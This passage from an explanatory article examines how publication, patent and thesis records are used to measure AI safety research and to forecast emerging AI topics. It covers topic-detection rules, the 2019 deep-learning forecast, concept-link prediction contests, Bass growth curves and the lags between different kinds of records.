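Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* presented ETO's 2% figure as a sign that research had fallen behind public debate. Silva and Oduro's count of 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk is stronger evidence of neglect, at least at the main conferences. Delaney and colleagues expect some subjects, including risks from interacting AI systems, to progress slowly without outside funding because companies have little incentive to study them.

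The alternative explanation is that the records miss much of the work. Under ETO's broad definition, the missing work can't change the result much. Adding all 2,138 forum posts that Kirchner and colleagues collected to ETO's first total of 30,000 would raise it by only 7%. Even if ETO had missed one safety document for every one it found, safety's share would now be about 6%. ETO's classifier also probably includes many articles that don't belong.

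Undercounting matters much more when AI safety is defined narrowly. A few hundred forum posts or company reports on controlling misaligned models would far outnumber the conference papers on that subject. The near absence of such papers shows that little of this work has passed through the main conferences, but it is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

Unpublished work can also make safety's share of research look too large. Delaney and colleagues note that companies may keep safety research private for commercial or security reasons, but companies also have strong reasons to hide how they make their models more capable. If a company has 20 safety projects and 180 others, and publishes one paper each on 10 of the safety projects and 40 of the others, safety will make up 20% of its papers but only 10% of its projects.

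## Can these records predict where AI research is going?

A chart of AI papers shows work that researchers have already published. Spotting an emerging topic is harder because it means judging that a small subject is about to become a large one. A forecast goes further by predicting a future figure that anyone can later check.

Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability at five leading AI conferences in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. They flagged it as an emerging topic and suggested that it might reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027.

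### What makes a technology emerging

Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, found that researchers used the term without agreeing on its meaning. They compared the definitions in 12 studies and combined them into five attributes:

- **Radical novelty.** The technology works on a new principle or puts an old one to a new use. Radio, for example, began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves.
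- **Relatively fast growth.** It grows faster than comparable technologies.
- **Coherence.** The work holds together as a recognisable subject over time.
- **Prominent impact.** It could change parts of the economy or society.
- **Uncertainty and ambiguity.** Its main effects lie in the future, so nobody yet knows what they will be.

Document counts are best at measuring growth. Analysts can also estimate novelty from the year a term first appears, and coherence from whether the same terms keep occurring together. Impact and uncertainty concern effects that haven't happened yet, and Rotolo and colleagues acknowledge that publication statistics can't fully cover all five attributes. According to *Detecting Emerging Technologies in Artificial Intelligence Scientific Ecosystem Using an Indicator-based Model* (2022), a 2018 definition for research topics replaced prominent impact with scientific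 impact, which analysts can approximate with citations.

Khanbayov and Kurban turned novelty and growth into rules for conference papers. They flag a topic if it meets four conditions:

1. It first reached three papers a year within the past three years.
2. It grew at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years.
3. It appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
4. It has between 5 and 300 papers a year.

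They applied these rules to 223 topics as of 2022 and checked which ones tripled by 2025. Of the 71 topics they flagged, 19 tripled, a precision of 27%. Random picks would have achieved 13.5%, because only 30 of the 223 topics tripled. The rules caught 19 of those 30, a recall of 63%. They missed interpretability as a whole, which grew 4.4-fold, because it was too old to count as new. They wrongly flagged federated learning, which trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices. It grew 2.5-fold, only slightly faster than the conferences.

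The test was less independent than it looks. Khanbayov and Kurban set the thresholds on data from 2017 to 2021, but they chose the criteria after studying five past successes, including 3D Gaussian splatting, a way of representing three-dimensional scenes that became a conference topic only in 2024. Knowing which topics had taken off probably improved the rules' score. A better test will be their list for 2026–2028, which includes reasoning, AI agents and retrieval-augmented generation (letting a language model look up documents before it answers). In the 2025 data, 126 topics met the conditions, and about 34 of them would triple if the rules were as precise as before.

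Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, searched public sources in September 2026 and found no company or public programme that had published an assessment of its past predictions. Gracia has an interest in the comparison because his company has its own detector for medical topics, but his figures show how much the choice of baseline matters. He counted a topic as a success if its yearly records tripled within three years and reached at least 100. About two of 120 topics drawn at random from the medical database PubMed would succeed, compared with about 27 of 120 drawn at random from the candidates that his detector considers.

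A method that ranks those candidates no better than chance could therefore look about 15 times better than chance. Gracia's detector found 85 successes, but he developed it knowing the outcomes. He has also sealed six timestamped lists of predictions, which he plans to judge in 2029 and 2030.

### The 2019 forecast about deep learning

In January 2019, *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) suggested in *MIT Technology Review* that the era of deep learning might be ending. Hao had tracked the words in every abstract from arXiv's "artificial intelligence" section up to 18 November 2018 and found three trends. From the late 1990s, words such as "logic" and "rule" gave way to "data" and "network" as researchers moved from hand-written rules to machine learning. Neural networks then overtook other learning methods in the 2010s, and reinforcement learning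 rose in the last few years of the data.

None of these trends pointed to a decline in deep learning. The suggestion came from a longer history in which a different technique had dominated each decade:

| Decade | Dominant technique, according to Hao |
|---|---|
| Late 1950s and 1960s | Neural networks |
| 1970s | Symbolic approaches |
| 1980s | Knowledge-based systems |
| 1990s | Bayesian networks |
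| 2000s | Support vector machines |
| 2010s | Neural networks |

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should be no different.

Six decades are very few from which to infer a cycle. The arXiv section began only in 1993, so its abstracts could test at most the last three decades. Hao also describes "steady competition" between several methods through the 1990s and 2000s, which is hard to reconcile with one technique dominating each decade.

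The categories also differ in breadth. A support vector machine is one kind of algorithm, while deep learning covers any neural network with many layers, so researchers can replace one design with another without leaving deep learning. They were already doing so when the article appeared, 19 months after Google published the transformer. Word counts also can't show why a technique succeeds, so they didn't indicate how much further neural networks could improve.

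Deep learning became more dominant instead. Today's large language models and diffusion models are both deep neural networks. At the five conferences that Khanbayov and Kurban studied, fewer than 340 papers a year had "language model" among their keywords up to 2022. That number rose to 944 in 2023, and was nearly four times as high in 2025. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) sorts 150 AI topics into rising, stable and declining groups, and suggests that deep learning's growing dominance may have overshadowed other subjects.

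Extending Hao's trend lines would have given a better forecast than the theory of cycles. Reinforcement learning also kept growing and slightly increased its share of conference papers between 2017 and 2025.

The forecast's wording makes its accuracy hard to judge. In a blog's copy of *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (2019), posted the same day, the subheading reads that the era "is coming to an end", while a later copy of the magazine's page has "may come to an end". Hao gave no date or measure for the end, and neither she nor Domingos said what would come next. The article's "soon" has passed, though the 2020s still have three years left.

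### Predicting which concepts researchers will combine

Forecasts of many small events are easier to score than forecasts of a few large ones. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2023), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues tried to predict which pairs of AI concepts researchers would study together for the first time. The long-term aim is a tool that suggests research projects to individual scientists, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *Artificial intelligence predicts the future of artificial intelligence research*.

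The team used software to extract candidate concepts from 143,000 arXiv papers dated 1992 to 2020, then removed mistakes by hand, leaving 64,719 concepts. They linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract contained both, producing about 17.9 million distinct links. Each contestant received the network as it stood one, three or five years before 2021, along with a list of 10 million unlinked pairs, and ranked the pairs by how likely they were to gain a link by 2021. In a harder-sounding version, contestants predicted which pairs would appear together in at least three papers.

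The score was the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen pair that formed a link above a randomly chosen pair that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best methods reached 0.93 for new links and more than 0.995 for pairs with at least three papers.

The strongest of the ten methods combined machine learning with hand-designed features. The winner used each concept's number of neighbours, its PageRank (a measure of how central it is in the network) and the overlap between two concepts' neighbours. Methods that learned their own features, including one based on a transformer, did worse. A simple method that added up the two concepts' numbers of links beat some of the learning methods.

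That result suggests that much of the predictability comes from popularity. "Neural network" is linked to so many concepts that a new concept will probably soon appear beside it. Such a forecast can be correct without being useful to a researcher.

The AUC also doesn't reflect how rare new links are. Only about 1–3% of the pairs on the list formed one. Suppose 2% do, and a method finds 80% of them while wrongly selecting 10% of the other pairs, which is consistent with an AUC of about 0.93. For every 10 million pairs, it would select 160,000 correct ones and 980,000 wrong ones. Its precision, the share of selected pairs that are correct, would be only 14%, though that is seven times better than chance.

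The concept list gave contestants some information about the future, because the team compiled it from papers up to 2020. In the 2019 network, 1,247 concepts had no links, probably because they came from later papers. A real forecaster in 2019 would not have known those concepts were about to appear. The method also can't predict a concept that nobody has named. Gracia describes an earlier system, AUGUR, that tries to do this by looking for older topics whose researchers are collaborating more and more quickly.

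Later studies tried to predict which combinations would matter. Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, built a network of topics in quantum physics and optics from 21 million papers and predicted which unlinked pairs would collect many citations within three years. The AUC was mostly above 0.9. It fell to about 0.67 when they considered only pairs that did form a link and used the model to separate those with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. Most of the original score had therefore come from predicting whether anyone would study the pair at all. The model's top suggestion for future research was to combine "renewable energy" with "cancer cell", which Gu and Krenn call a very high-risk bet.

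*Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used computer science papers from three conferences on data mining and information retrieval. Its system, MiroGraph, uses several language models to design and calculate features. Half the concept pairs in the test were high-impact, so guessing would give a macro F1 score (the average F1 score for the two classes) of about 0.5. MiroGraph scored 0.68–0.75 when the training and test pairs came from the same years, and 0.62–0.64 on later years, which included many concepts absent from training. On one conference's papers, another method scored 0.73 on the same years but 0.53 on later ones, so a good score on familiar years is weak evidence of forecasting ability.

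Whole topics are also hard to forecast. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used about 98,000 AI papers from October 2023 to September 2025 to predict how each of 202 topics' share of papers would change from the first year to the second. It scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average change for every topic. Extending each topic's trend scored 0.15, and the best method, which gave more weight to topics with highly cited authors, scored 0.17. Ranking topics by recent citations put them in a better order but badly misjudged the size of the changes, with an R² of −2.37. These methods were all simple, so better ones may exist.

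Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, asked language models for up to five ideas at a time, then had another model check whether later papers had pursued them. Qwen2.5, an older open model, scored above GPT-4.1. The team found that Qwen2.5's ideas were broader. Broad ideas are more likely to match a later paper, although the team could not measure how much this helped. The magazine's "may come to an end" forecast has the same advantage because it is vague.

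### Growth curves from patents

Another approach assumes that a technology grows along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. Frank Bass published the best-known formula in 1969 to predict sales of new products:

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + q × F(t)

F(t) is the share of eventual buyers who have bought by time t, and f(t) is the rate at which people are buying. The left side is therefore the rate of buying among those who haven't bought yet. It depends on p, the tendency to buy independently, and q, the tendency to imitate earlier buyers. If m is the eventual total, solving the equation gives the number of buyers so far:

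N(t) = m × p × (1 − g) / (p + q × g)

Here g is e^(−(p+q)t), which falls from 1 towards 0 over time. For patents, N(t) is the number of patents up to time t. The analyst finds the values of m, p and q that best fit the known years and extends the curve.

The weakness is that early data contain little information about the ceiling. The first curve in the table has a ceiling of 10,000 patents, with p at 1% and q at 40%. The second has a ceiling of 50,000, with p at 0.2% and q at 40.8%.

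| Years since the start | Total patents, ceiling of 10,000 | Total patents, ceiling of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 123 |
| 3 | 558 | 584 |
| 5 | 1,417 | 1,598 |
| 10 | 5,914 | 11,224 |
| 15 | 9,194 | 34,763 |

The totals differ by only 5% after three years, less than the error of many patent searches, but after 15 years one is almost four times the other. Truncation makes this worse because it can look like a technology reaching its ceiling.

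*A Study on the Deduction and Diffusion of Promising Artificial Intelligence Technology* (Lee and Oh, 2020) applied the Bass model to AI. Lee and Oh used LDA to find 11 topics in 9,556 American patents granted between 2010 and 2019. A regression identified three topics as promising (augmented and virtual reality, image recognition, and identification technology) and five as mature, including natural language processing and machine learning platforms. They then fitted Bass curves to the promising topics, but they warn that too little data can distort all three values in the formula.

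The sorting into promising and mature topics has already proved wrong for language. By WIPO's count, patent families on large language models grew 16-fold between 2023 and 2025. Patents granted by 2019 mostly came from applications filed by 2017, so few could have reflected the transformer. Lee and Oh also switched to newer classification codes for patents after 2016. One of these codes covered image recognition at the time, so the switch may explain some of that topic's apparent promise.

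### A model of boom and bust

The Bass model has a fixed ceiling, but one technology can enlarge the market for another. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a model in which ceilings rise. Each of ten technologies is connected to about five others and has four quantities, which change over time as follows:

- change in supply = b × investment − d × supply
- change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand/ceiling) − α × supply × demand
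- change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment
- change in ceiling = σ × (demand for connected technologies − own demand), or zero if this is negative

Sales satisfy demand and attract investment, which later increases supply. Because of this delay, supply can overshoot. The setting α controls how strongly sales attract investment, and σ controls how much demand for one technology raises the ceilings of the others.

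For a single technology with a fixed ceiling, the model settles into a steady state when α is between 0.001 and 0.005 and oscillates when α is higher. The network can become unstable at a lower α. When α is 0.001, the technologies reach a steady state if σ is 0.001 but go through irregular booms and busts if σ is 0.005. Two runs that start almost identically soon diverge, and demand eventually collapses to zero.

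This result describes how the equations behave. Roman and Bertolotti chose the settings to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and did not fit them to AI investment, papers or patents. Their closest comparison is with 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens (digital certificates of ownership), based on the similar shape of the two charts. Many other models can produce irregular booms, so the resemblance is weak evidence for this one. They write that a new AI winter is not inevitable, and the model can't predict when one would happen.

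Their policy advice also fits poorly with the results. They recommend less investment and more sharing of knowledge between technologies, but a higher σ pushes the full model from stability into boom and bust. They partly address this by arguing that connections should not concentrate on a few dominant technologies, since the model becomes unstable sooner when they do.

### Do the records follow a fixed order?

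If papers always led patents or theses by the same interval, analysts could use today's papers to forecast those records. The delays known for AI are of very different kinds:

| Delay | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Paper to code | One week | The transformer |
| Patent filing to publication | Normally 18 months | Patent offices' rules |
| Surge in GenAI papers to surge in published patents | About two years | WIPO's yearly counts |
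| Start to end of a doctorate | Often four years or more | Length of study |
| A topic's first appearance at scale to its surge across AI conferences | One to three years, about two on average | Five topics chosen by Khanbayov and Kurban |

The last row gives the best measured lead for AI topics, but it covers only conference papers, so it doesn't show when patents or theses will follow. Khanbayov and Kurban also chose five topics that had succeeded, so their sample leaves out topics that appeared and then faded, which would have no delay to measure.

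Most of the two-year gap between GenAI papers and patents arises because patent offices keep new applications secret for a period. Measured by filing date, patents trailed papers by only about six months. For a single invention, the patent filing can come first, as when Google filed its first transformer application 20 days before the paper appeared.

The delay also differs between techniques, as the continued growth in GAN patents showed, and between kinds of code. Researchers often release a method's original code with the paper, but most AI projects on GitHub build on existing libraries and may appear years later.

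New techniques therefore often become public in a similar order, with papers and code first, patents next and theses last. This order is much weaker evidence of who had an idea first. To test for a stable lag, an analyst would need to follow a few hundred topics through all four records, dating patents by filing and theses by the student's starting year. The analyst would then check whether earlier papers improve forecasts of later patents and theses on topics not used to fit the model. Publication dates can mislead such tests, as they did in the study of patents and Google searches.

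Records that take years to appear, such as theses, are sometimes easy to forecast because the work behind them is already under way. The number of theses on language models should keep rising for several years, and probably would even if researchers began to abandon the subject tomorrow.
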